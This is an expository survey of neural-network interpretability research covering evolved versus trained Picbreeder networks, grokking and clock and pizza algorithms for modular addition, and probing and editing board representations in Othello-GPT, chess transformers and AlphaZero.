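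Each network in the experiment draws one picture. The inputs are a pixel's coordinates x and y, its distance from the centre and a constant, and the outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture shows the network's response to every possible input. Similarly, colouring every pixel according to a neuron's activation there shows everything that neuron computes. Some neurons apply unusual functions, such as a bell curve, which gives the same activation at x and −x. Anything the network computes from that activation and y alone is left-right symmetric.

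One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, and the visitor picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made the next generation by changing the networks' weights and sometimes adding neurons or connections. There was no set target, and visitors could continue from pictures that others had published. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Its ancestors became symmetric early, long before any looked like a skull.

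Kumar and colleagues first rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. Where a connection in the original skipped some layers, they added neurons that pass the value along. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull's 256 × 256 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the new picture was indistinguishable from the old one.

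In the evolved network, the neuron pictures were symmetric from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. It had only 24 distinct neuron pictures in total. The trained network had many more, most of them irregular, finely detailed patchworks, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time over a range of values and redrew the picture for each value. In the evolved network, one weight changed how wide the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. A butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder gave similar results, and in the evolved apple network a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Kumar and colleagues chose the printed examples to be attractive but representative,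 and published the full set online.

A rotation can make orderly activations look arbitrary neuron by neuron, so the trained network might have had a hidden orderly structure. To check, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along the directions in which its activations vary most, and the pictures became only slightly more regular. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on which neurons carry which information. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still fell apart. These checks don't cover every possible way of redescribing the network, but they make a hidden orderly structure unlikely. Networks with standard neurons, which replace negative totals with zero, were also irregular inside.

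### From pictures to large models

The experiment shows that networks with the same outputs can be very different inside even when nobody designs them to be, but it is much weaker evidence about large models.

One reason is that the network was trained on a single picture, with every pixel as a training example. It never had to generalise, and a symmetric mechanism would not have reduced its error further. A language model is trained on many different texts that contain the same regularity, and it has to predict new ones. Kumar and colleagues say that a network trained on many skulls might discover symmetry, but might also just accumulate more fragments. They leave that experiment to future work.

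The networks being compared also differ in more than their training algorithm. People selected the Picbreeder networks over many generations, which favored networks that produced appealing variations when changed slightly. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which NEAT, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. So the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

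A network's architecture also affects its internal structure. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, randomised the remaining weights and trained them by gradient descent. Many of the resulting neuron pictures were partly symmetric. They also started from densely connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons whose pictures closely resembled another's in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its neuron pictures more regular. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not make the pictures more regular.

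The benefit also depended on having the right number of layers, which differed from picture to picture. Do and colleagues measured the benefit by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the result still showed, for instance, a skull. A weight that hardly affects the picture also passes this test, so a high score could partly reflect robustness.

For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, ChatGPT's image generator could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. The researchers infer that each model had separate mechanisms for what should be a single skill. But pictures of human hands are far more common than pictures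 of ape hands, and a shared mechanism might also fail on unfamiliar material.

GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model can give the right output for every input and still be fractured, as the skull example shows. That is true, but it also means we have to examine a model's internals to tell whether it is fractured, because neither the old mistakes nor the later successes are enough.

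Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, take the hypothesis seriously but find the evidence mixed. They cite a study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They also cite several groups that found that language models represent counting, colours and the days of the week with smooth, regular structures. They suggest that models may have unified representations of topics with plenty of training data and fractured representations of topics with little.

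### Modular addition: a compact solution and its rival

The best evidence that gradient descent can find a compact general mechanism comes from modular addition. Adding modulo m means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by m, as on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on some modular arithmetic problems and tested them on the rest. The networks soon got every training problem right but still failed on the others. Much later, their accuracy on the others rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

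Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network computes after it has generalised. For a few whole numbers k, it places each number a on a circle at the angle θₐ = 2πka/m, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with the identities

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b

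The score for a candidate answer c is then a weighted sum, over the chosen values of k, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/m)

Each of these terms reaches its maximum when c is the correct remainder.

With m = 12 and k = 1, the numbers 10 and 5 lie at 300° and 150°. These angles add up to 450°, the same direction as 90°, which is the angle for 3. The answer 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, so a small error could change the outcome. When the term for k = 5 is added, the answer 3 scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1. The same steps work for all 144 pairs of numbers.

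Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that other networks solve the task differently. They called the method above the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between the points for 10 and 5 lies in the direction 225°, and doubling that gives 450° again. The general formula is

½(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) = cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) × cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2)

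and the same holds with sines in place of cos θₐ, cos θ_b and the last factor. So the direction of the midpoint gives the sum, while its distance from the centre depends on the difference between the numbers. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre itself and has no direction. The network then has to rely on other values of k.

Both methods are compact, apply one procedure to every input, and give the same top-scoring answers. A clock network's scores depend only on a + b − c, but a pizza network's scores also shrink as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in architecture or starting weights could lead a network to learn one method, the other, or several in parallel. So a researcher who has fully reverse engineered one network cannot assume that another network with the same answers works the same way.

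### Training for regular insides

Sheppard and colleagues wanted to push gradient descent towards regular representations directly. Their method uses what they call unified factored organizers, or UFOs. An organizer is a second, smaller network that receives activation patterns from the main network, compresses each one into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the original. The main network then trains on

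total error = task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. Patterns that are easy to compress reduce the total. The method rescales every pattern to a standard size first, because otherwise the main network could lower the reconstruction error just by shrinking its activations. The organizer itself learns only from the cases it already reconstructs best, which stops it from adapting to irregular patterns.

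The researchers first trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly. With an organizer, more of the neuron pictures were symmetric, and some showed recognisable parts of the butterfly. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the published examples trained with an organizer drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than a network trained without one.

They then studied grokking by training small transformers on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97 and recording how long each took to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Most of the baseline runs included weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero during training. The organizers in the table worked on attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each part of its input.

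| Training method | Median steps to 99% | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay alone | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay, organizer for single attention links | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay, organizer for whole layers | 13,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay, untrained organizer for whole layers | 33,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Organizer for single attention links, no weight decay | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
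| Organizer for whole layers, no weight decay | 16,000 | 8 of 8 |

The largest reductions in training steps are about 12-fold with weight decay and 114-fold without it. These figures include only the main network's steps, and each step takes more computation when an organizer must also be run and trained. In one version, an organizer with fixed random weights cut the number of steps to a third, so much of the benefit there may come from compression of any kind. In another version, the fixed organizer prevented seven of eight runs from generalising in the time allowed.

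The results are good evidence that pressure towards compressible activations can speed up generalisation. They are weaker evidence that the networks end up with unified representations, since how quickly a network generalises doesn't show which algorithm it learned. So far, the method has worked only on small networks and small sets of problems.

### Why fragmentation may be the default

*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) offers an explanation for both kinds of result. It argues that networks tend to be fragmented inside for three reasons. Fragmented solutions are plentiful, because a large network can fit its data in many ways and can even memorise random labels. They are easy to find, because gradient descent makes small changes that can improve one group of cases at a time. And they are stable, because a fragmented solution that gets every training example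 right leaves no error for the training procedure to correct.

Freeborn concludes that unification is possible only under two conditions. Something must keep favouring simpler solutions after the network has stopped making errors, and the subject must contain a simple regularity that the network can represent. Modular addition with weight decay meets both conditions. The form of the input may also matter, since giving each number its own token keeps the arithmetic structure intact.

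A longer paper by Freeborn, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), distinguishes two forms of fragmentation. In one, the network relies on a stand-in that happens to predict well in the training data, like the ruler in the photographs of skin lesions. In the other, the internal representation is in pieces, like the two halves of the trained skull. Freeborn doesn't treat every collection of local computations as a failure, because well-organised pieces can still capture the structure of a subject.

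Freeborn's claim about stability goes too far in saying that a network without weight decay stays in the memorising phase indefinitely. In experiments by Sheppard and colleagues, all eight networks with neither weight decay nor an organizer eventually generalised, though they needed about 13 times as many steps as networks with weight decay. The pressure towards simplicity therefore affected how soon they generalised rather than whether they did. Gradient descent may supply some of that pressure itself. Braun and colleagues note that their findings fit the view that it is inherently biased towards certain well-behaved solutions.

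Freeborn mainly contrasts the small transformers with language models that learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. Researchers who examined such language models found many separate heuristics, including neurons that respond when a number falls within a certain range. Freeborn attributes this to tokens that break numbers into pieces and to a lack of pressure specific to arithmetic. But the language models also differ from the small transformers in size, data and training objective, so the contrast doesn't isolate either cause. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay too, which suggests that a general pressure towards small weights isn't enough to unify the heuristics behind every skill.

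On Freeborn's account, a network trained on Othello could learn either a general rule or a collection of separate patterns. One simple rule about straight lines covers every square and direction, but a complete set of 1,036 patterns identifies the legal moves just as well. Once a network has learned the complete set, it makes no mistakes about legality for training to correct.

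## Decoding the board from a network's activations

A network's legal moves don't show whether it has learned the rule about straight lines or the 1,036 separate patterns, or whether it tracks the discs at all. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of Othello moves, then looked for a representation of the board in its activations.

### Othello-GPT

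The network, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer with 8 layers. For each move in the list, every layer produces 512 activations. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. These tokens are arbitrary labels, so the input doesn't show even that C4 is next to D4.

Li and colleagues trained one copy on expert human games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Both were trained to predict the next move in the record, whether or not it was good. On new games, the highest-ranked move was illegal in 0.01% of positions for the copy trained on random games, 5.17% for the copy trained on human games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

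To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy of the network after removing every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. On sequences it had never seen, its highest-ranked move was illegal only 0.02% of the time. A stored list of games can't explain that result, though some of the positions may have been familiar, because different sequences can lead to the same position.

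The next step was to train probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 activations for each of the three states and picks the state with the highest total. A nonlinear probe is a small network with a middle layer, so it can combine the activations in more complicated ways. The table shows the lowest error rate at any layer, in per cent.

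| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on human games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Probes do better than chance even on an untrained network, because random weights still pass on some information about the moves, so the relevant measure is how much training the network lowers the error. Training lowered the error of nonlinear probes from 25.4% to 1.7% but hardly changed that of linear probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, though not in a simple linear form.

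### Editing the board inside the network

A network may carry information that it never uses, like the larger of the two inputs in the distance network. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations so that the probe read a different board, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. For example, they turned a white disc on E6 black as follows.

1. They ran the network on the moves so far and stopped after the fourth layer.
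2. They adjusted the activations for the latest move by gradient descent until the probe reported a black disc on E6. If x stands for the activations and L for the probe's error measured against the altered board, each step replaces x with x − α ∂L/∂x, where α is the step size. All weights stay fixed.
3. They ran the next layer, adjusted its activations in the same way, and continued to the last layer.

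The edit has to be repeated because later layers also use unedited activations. In an example from Li and colleagues, a single edit had largely disappeared one layer later.

The researchers compared the edited network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten highest-ranked moves and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them, so each wrong move counted as two errors. Over 1,000 test cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, while the unedited network averaged 2.68 against the same altered boards. Since errors come in pairs, the edited network made none in at least 94% of cases.

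In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can produce. The average in these cases was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This result is more convincing because memorised replies to lists of moves could not explain correct predictions for a board that no legal list of moves leads to.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to find which squares each prediction depends on. They changed one square at a time and recorded how the probability of the top move changed. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a strong effect were nearly always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares mattered too, which fits the training data, since good players consider more than legality.

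### Mine, yours or empty

The linear probes failed because Othello-GPT codes discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reported this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

The record "C4, C3" shows how the two codings differ. After Black plays C4, it is White's turn and the disc on D4 is black, so it is "yours", meaning the opponent's. White's reply on C3 turns that disc white, but now it is Black's turn, so the disc is still "yours". The disc on E4 stays black throughout but changes from "yours" to "mine".

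A little algebra shows why a linear probe for colour fails on such a code. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe would need numbers a, b and c that make am + bt + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require

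a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

and adding these gives c > 0. The two white cases require

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

which gives c < 0. No such numbers exist. A nonlinear probe can work out the product m × t, and a linear probe can read m directly.

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues read the board from the same network using a linear probe that was right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 75% for the linear colour probe. Editing also became simpler because each state of each square corresponds to a direction in the activations. The researchers could change a disc's owner by adding a multiple of one vector at every layer, which gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Removing a disc gave an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

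They also found that the network may not need the complete board late in the game. They compared the first layer at which the probe had all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the network's own final step would have produced the correct legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so simpler cues might be enough. But edits to the network's internal board still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them. The network may therefore have more than one way of finding legal moves.

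Language models other than Othello-GPT also seem to learn the board when trained on Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They consider their results more direct evidence of this learning than earlier work had provided.

### Objections to probes

Researchers train a probe on the correct answers, so a powerful probe might learn to work out the board by itself from activations that preserve only the list of moves. For Othello, the results on untrained networks count against this, since the same nonlinear probe had an error rate of about 25% on them. The linear probe of Nanda and colleagues is stronger evidence against it, because a weighted sum can't follow lines of discs across a board and flip them.

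A simple probe can, however, miss a representation that exists. The linear colour probes did so because the researchers had looked for the wrong quantity. Nanda and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imagined network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between them. The neuron represents the distance nonlinearly, but it is a linear representation of the squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. Whether it counts as a linear representation therefore depends on which quantity the researcher considers natural.

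A probe may also succeed because the answer is already easy to read from the input. Any information about the board in a network's activations must already be in its input, since the activations are computed from it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, compare this to an image with scrambled pixels, which holds the same information as the original but is much harder to interpret. A layer can make information easier to read, and a probe measures how easy it has become. But some facts are easy to read from the start. In Othello, for example, a square outside the centre is empty if its token has not yet appeared, so we learn very little about the network when a probe correctly identifies such a square as empty.

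### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against two reference points. The floor F is the score that a predictor can reach from a simple description of the input, without the network. The ceiling C is the best score that the full input allows. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe with score R recovers is

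U = (R − F) / (C − F)

U is 0 for a probe that does no better than the simple description and 1 for a probe that recovers everything the input allows.

For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg computed floors from three descriptions of the game, each adding to the one before. None includes which discs flip. The table compares the floors with a linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty", which was right 98.6% of the time.

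| Description of the game | Floor | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The square's position and the move number | 0.62 | 96% |
| Also whether either player used the square in the last four moves, and its distance from the latest move | 0.66 | 96% |
| Also whether anyone has ever played there, who did, and how long ago | 0.81 | 92% |

The richest description amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. It is a demanding baseline, since it gives four squares in five correctly, whereas always guessing the most common state gives fewer than half. When Garg restricted the floor to linear predictors as well, it came to 0.803, and the calculation is

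U = (0.986 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.183 / 0.197 ≈ 0.93

So the activations contain nearly everything that flipping adds to the position, in a form that a weighted sum can read.

For the labels "black", "white" and "empty", the result is the opposite. A linear probe scored 0.745, below the linear floor of 0.762, which makes U about −0.07. The probe recovered nothing beyond where the players put their discs, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips.

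The answer depends on the chosen floor. Garg notes that a description that estimated flips by rules of thumb would set a higher floor and leave less headroom. The 93% therefore shows that the network does more than record where discs were placed, but it doesn't exclude the possibility that the network works out flips from many local rules.

Garg also applied the method to other well-known probing results. Gurnee and Tegmark had decoded the locations of cities and other places from language models. Their probe on the largest model had an R² of 0.91 for places around the world, meaning it accounted for 91% of the variation in location. Garg reached 0.61 from the spelling of the names alone, so the probe closed 77% of the gap between that score and a perfect 1. For places within New York City, spelling reached 0.33 and the probe only 0.36. Garg also examined probes that read a user's age, gender,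 education and social status from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A simple classifier that counted words and letter combinations in the conversations did about as well.

Noisier data can lower a probe's score by lowering the ceiling, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents the quantity less well. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task for which the best possible score can be calculated. When the data became less informative, a probe's score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it.

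### Information that goes unused

Floors and ceilings don't show whether a network uses the information a probe can read. The difference is clear in Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. The same weights can therefore imitate a beginner or an expert. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) selected positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low rating settings and finds the best move at high ones, then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces.

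The probes were right about 96% of the time at every setting, although Maia-2 chose the best move in 14% of these positions at the lowest settings and 89% at the highest. The settings changed the play without removing the concepts from the activations. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves. At the lowest settings, accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. So the activations behind the weak play usually held enough information to choose the best move, but the original last layer did not use it. The new layer may have used information other than the 172 concepts, however.

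A probe alone could not have revealed this, because its accuracy was the same whether the play was weak or strong. Researchers usually answer this objection by intervening on the network, as in the edits to Othello-GPT. Those edits worked well, but the conclusion applies only to the network tested, and some chess probes have accurately decoded information that turned out to have little causal role.

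### One board for several sets of rules

Othello-GPT learns only one set of rules. A network trained on several versions of the game might keep a separate board for each version or use the same board for all of them. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested this by training networks on equal mixtures of two games, drawn from ordinary Othello and three variants.

- In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line.
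- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with scrambled tokens, so the token for one square stands for another.

Chawla and colleagues also used the directions from probes for ordinary Othello to change discs in NoMidFlip and DelFlank games. The predicted moves changed almost as reliably as with probes made for those games.

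The directions for Othello and Iago had an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of each layer's activations, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for the best rotation between two random sets of directions. When the researchers gave the network an ordinary Othello record and rotated the activations at any layer but the last, it predicted the matching Iago moves almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the network holds the board in a single form that doesn't depend on the names of the squares.

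Sharing one board between Othello and NoMidFlip is difficult because the same list of moves can produce different positions in the two games. Chawla and colleagues found that the network's directions for the two games differ mainly on squares where the positions are likely to differ. They also traced a short path through the fourth and fifth layers that determines which game's rules the network applies. When the list of moves fitted both games, the network gave Othello's moves 48% of the probability it assigned to moves legal in only one game. Pushing the activations along this path in one direction raised that share to 68%, and pushing them in the other direction lowered it to 1%.

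With DelFlank, the network did not maintain both positions. On records that fit both games, probes at the fifth layer read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with 67%. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal Othello after ten moves, so the network had almost no training examples in which tracking a second board would have helped. All the experiments used pairs of games and one size of network, which leaves open how many sets of rules can share one board.

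### Traces of illegal moves

A board position doesn't include the rules that determine how it turns into the next one. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules by studying how Othello-GPT's activations respond to illegal moves. They distinguished moves to an occupied square, moves that trap no opposing discs, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and identify the kind of violation.

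They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how much the activations shift from one move to the next, and compares the four shifts before a move with the four from that move onwards. After an illegal move, the shifts tend to be smaller than usual for that stage of the game. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, the detector scores the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For moves that trap nothing, the figure is about 76%.

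Cao and colleagues raised the overall figure to about 75% with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned patterns. The scores of legal and illegal moves still overlap considerably. They did not test whether changing these activations would make the network break a rule. They also did not compare the probes with a baseline, which matters because one kind of violation, playing on an occupied square, is easy to recognise from the list of moves. The results show that activations differ between legal and illegal moves, but not that the network represents the rules.

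### Chess networks trained on human games

The best results on Othello come from networks trained on random games, which are unlike most real data. Nanda and colleagues got poor results when they tried their methods on the network trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the collection of human games was too small. Karvonen could test this with chess, because billions of games are available online.

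Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million chess games from Lichess. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, with a rating of roughly 1300. In a sample of 100 games, each had diverged from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

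Each square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possible states. Linear probes identified the correct state 99.6% of the time in the larger network and 74.7% of the time in a copy with random weights. So a network trained on enough human games can develop a readable board. Karvonen did not compute a floor of Garg's kind. It might be high, since chess notation gives the piece that moves and the square it moves to, and pieces never change colour.

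Karvonen tested the network's internal board by deleting a piece that the network was about to move. The edit subtracted that piece's direction from the activations and left the written record of moves unchanged. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the larger network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because the network still tried to move the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edit had a large effect but was less precise than in Othello, and in one example it also made the network's other pawns harder to decode.

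Human games also differ from random ones in that the players' strength helps to predict their moves. A linear probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when the network's weights were random. Karvonen then took the difference between the average activations in strong and weak games and added it to the network's activations during play. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, while subtracting the difference lowered the win rate to 5.9%. In games from the normal starting position, the gain was small, from 69.6% to 72.3%.

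One explanation is that random moves resemble weak players' moves, so the network predicts more weak moves. If so, the win rate without the edit understated the network's ability, much as Maia-2's weak play understated its own.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people use to judge a position. Decoding the board itself would show nothing, because the network receives the board as its input. AlphaZero had learned only from its own games, so it could not have copied these concepts from human play.

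The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some concepts came from the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8, which scores features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). Another 116 were more specific, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer and at many stages of the network's training. A penalty on the probes' weights favored probes that used few of the 16,384 activations in each layer.

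Two controls addressed the objections to probes. In one, the probe received the network's input instead of its activations, as a baseline. In the other, the probe predicted random numbers assigned to the positions, to test whether it could fit anything. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the input. After 64,000 of the million training steps, probes predicted Stockfish's total score with an R² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards.

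That score is less surprising because AlphaZero trains its network to predict who will win, and Stockfish's score estimates much the same thing. More specific concepts are better evidence, and probes were also accurate on whether the opponent can capture the queen and whether there is a threat of checkmate. Accuracy for checks, threats and queen captures rose over the first few layers, which suggests that the network computes possible moves in those layers.

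At about 32,000 training steps, many concepts started to become easier to decode, and AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. Early in training, the value of the pieces on each side predicted the network's evaluation best, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run gave very similar results. But McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure correlation, and they didn't edit the concepts to see whether AlphaZero's moves would change.

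### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only what a researcher thinks to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players did not already have. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, and searched for directions without naming the concepts in advance.

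For each candidate concept, the researchers looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied a set of constraints. Keeping this sum small leaves out activations that the concept doesn't need. The constraints drew on AlphaZero's search as well as its network, because the researchers wanted concepts that motivate a plan over several moves. They then filtered the candidates in two ways.

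- A concept had to be teachable. Another AI system that did not have the concept had to do better on a related task after learning it.
- A concept had to be new. Its vector had to contain something present in the activations for AlphaZero's own games but absent from those for human games.

Schut and colleagues turned the remaining concepts into puzzles, each with a typical position and AlphaZero's continuation. In one, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board.

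Four top grandmasters tried to find the right moves, studied AlphaZero's choices and then tried again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time. Their comments also showed that they understood the plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles.

The experiment tests decoding without relying on human labels. If a vector were an arbitrary mixture of activations, the positions it picked out would have little in common, and people would probably learn little from them. But the study had only four participants and compared their answers with their own earlier ones, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of position. It also measured whether their moves matched AlphaZero's, not whether they won more games.

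### The same board from different computations

The probes and edits show that Othello-GPT's activations contain the board in a simple form and that its predictions depend on it. They don't show how the weights produce that board. A network could compute who owns the disc on D4 with a general procedure for following lines, or with hundreds of separate rules about particular moves on particular squares. If both methods produced the same activations, a probe would find the same board in either case, and an edit would have the same effect because it changes the activations after the network has computed the board.

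Karvonen's two chess networks show that boards can be decoded with similar accuracy from networks that compute them differently. The board decoded from the smaller network was most accurate at layer 6 of 8, but the board decoded from the larger network didn't reach comparable accuracy until layer 12 of 16. The larger network computed the board over twice as many layers, although it presumably could have used fewer.

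A person who replays an Othello game updates the board after every move, up to 60 times. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need a layer for each update to do the same, and Othello-GPT has only 8. It must therefore work out the effects of many moves at once. To find out how, researchers have to trace its representation of the board back through the weights that produce it.

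## Reverse engineering the computation in Othello and chess networks

To find out how Othello-GPT produces its board, researchers have to follow the computation from layer to layer. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which copy information from one place in the input to another, such as from an earlier move to the latest one, and neurons, which combine the information at a single place. Both add their results to a running total of activations, so a later layer can strengthen or cancel an earlier contribution. Othello-GPT has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, each with 8 attention heads and 2,048 neurons.

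In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues examined the parts of Othello-GPT in detail. Their best guess was that it computes the state of the board with a bag of heuristics, many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board.

### A local rule and its mistakes

Keeping track of empty squares takes little computation, because a square outside the centre stays empty until someone plays there. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a case study from the same project, traces this computation to the network's first layer, layer 0. The input to that layer records the square just played, and some of its attention heads pass this information on to later moves.

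Ownership is harder because discs change owner during the game. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* starts with one square in one game and finds a rule that the network applies in all games. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network uses two layers to shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" (the opponent's).

1. In layer 0, attention heads bring together the information about which squares are occupied.
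2. In layer 1, neuron 421 becomes active if the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.
3. The neuron's outgoing weights add the directions for "theirs" on B4, C4 and D4 to the running total.

Suppose Black plays A4 when B4 and C4 are white and D4 is black. The move flips B4 and C4, so B4, C4 and D4 are now all black. White moves next, so these three discs count as "theirs", which is what the neuron adds.

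But the rule does not depend on the colours of the discs. Suppose instead that D4 is white, E4 is empty, and A4 is legal only because it traps a white disc on a diagonal. Nothing in row 4 flips, and all three discs still belong to White, but the neuron pushes them towards "theirs" anyway. Lin and colleagues found that after such a misfire the network needs more layers to identify the right owner, but it usually succeeds. They also saw a probe's readings for many squares rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network adds up rules that are often but not always right.

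One traced rule can't show that the whole board comes from rules of this kind. The case study presents that as a hypothesis.

### Neurons that match board patterns

Once the network has represented the board, it still has to find the legal moves. Each of the 1,036 patterns described earlier makes a move on one square legal, and each square has between 15 and 18 patterns.

Lin and colleagues compared these patterns with single neurons. They counted a neuron as "on" when its activation passed a threshold. On 60,000 boards, they checked whether each neuron was on exactly when one of a group of patterns was present, where all the patterns in a group made the same move legal. They scored the match with F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. For example, a neuron scores 0.99 if it is on in 100 positions, correctly in 99 of them, and is off in one other position where it should be on.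 In the second half of the network, 610 neurons scored above 0.99.

*othello gpt 1* (2025) describes a neuron, number 415 in layer 5, that responds strongly when F2 is empty, F3 holds an opposing disc and F4 holds one of the player's own. Its output raises the score of F2 as a move.

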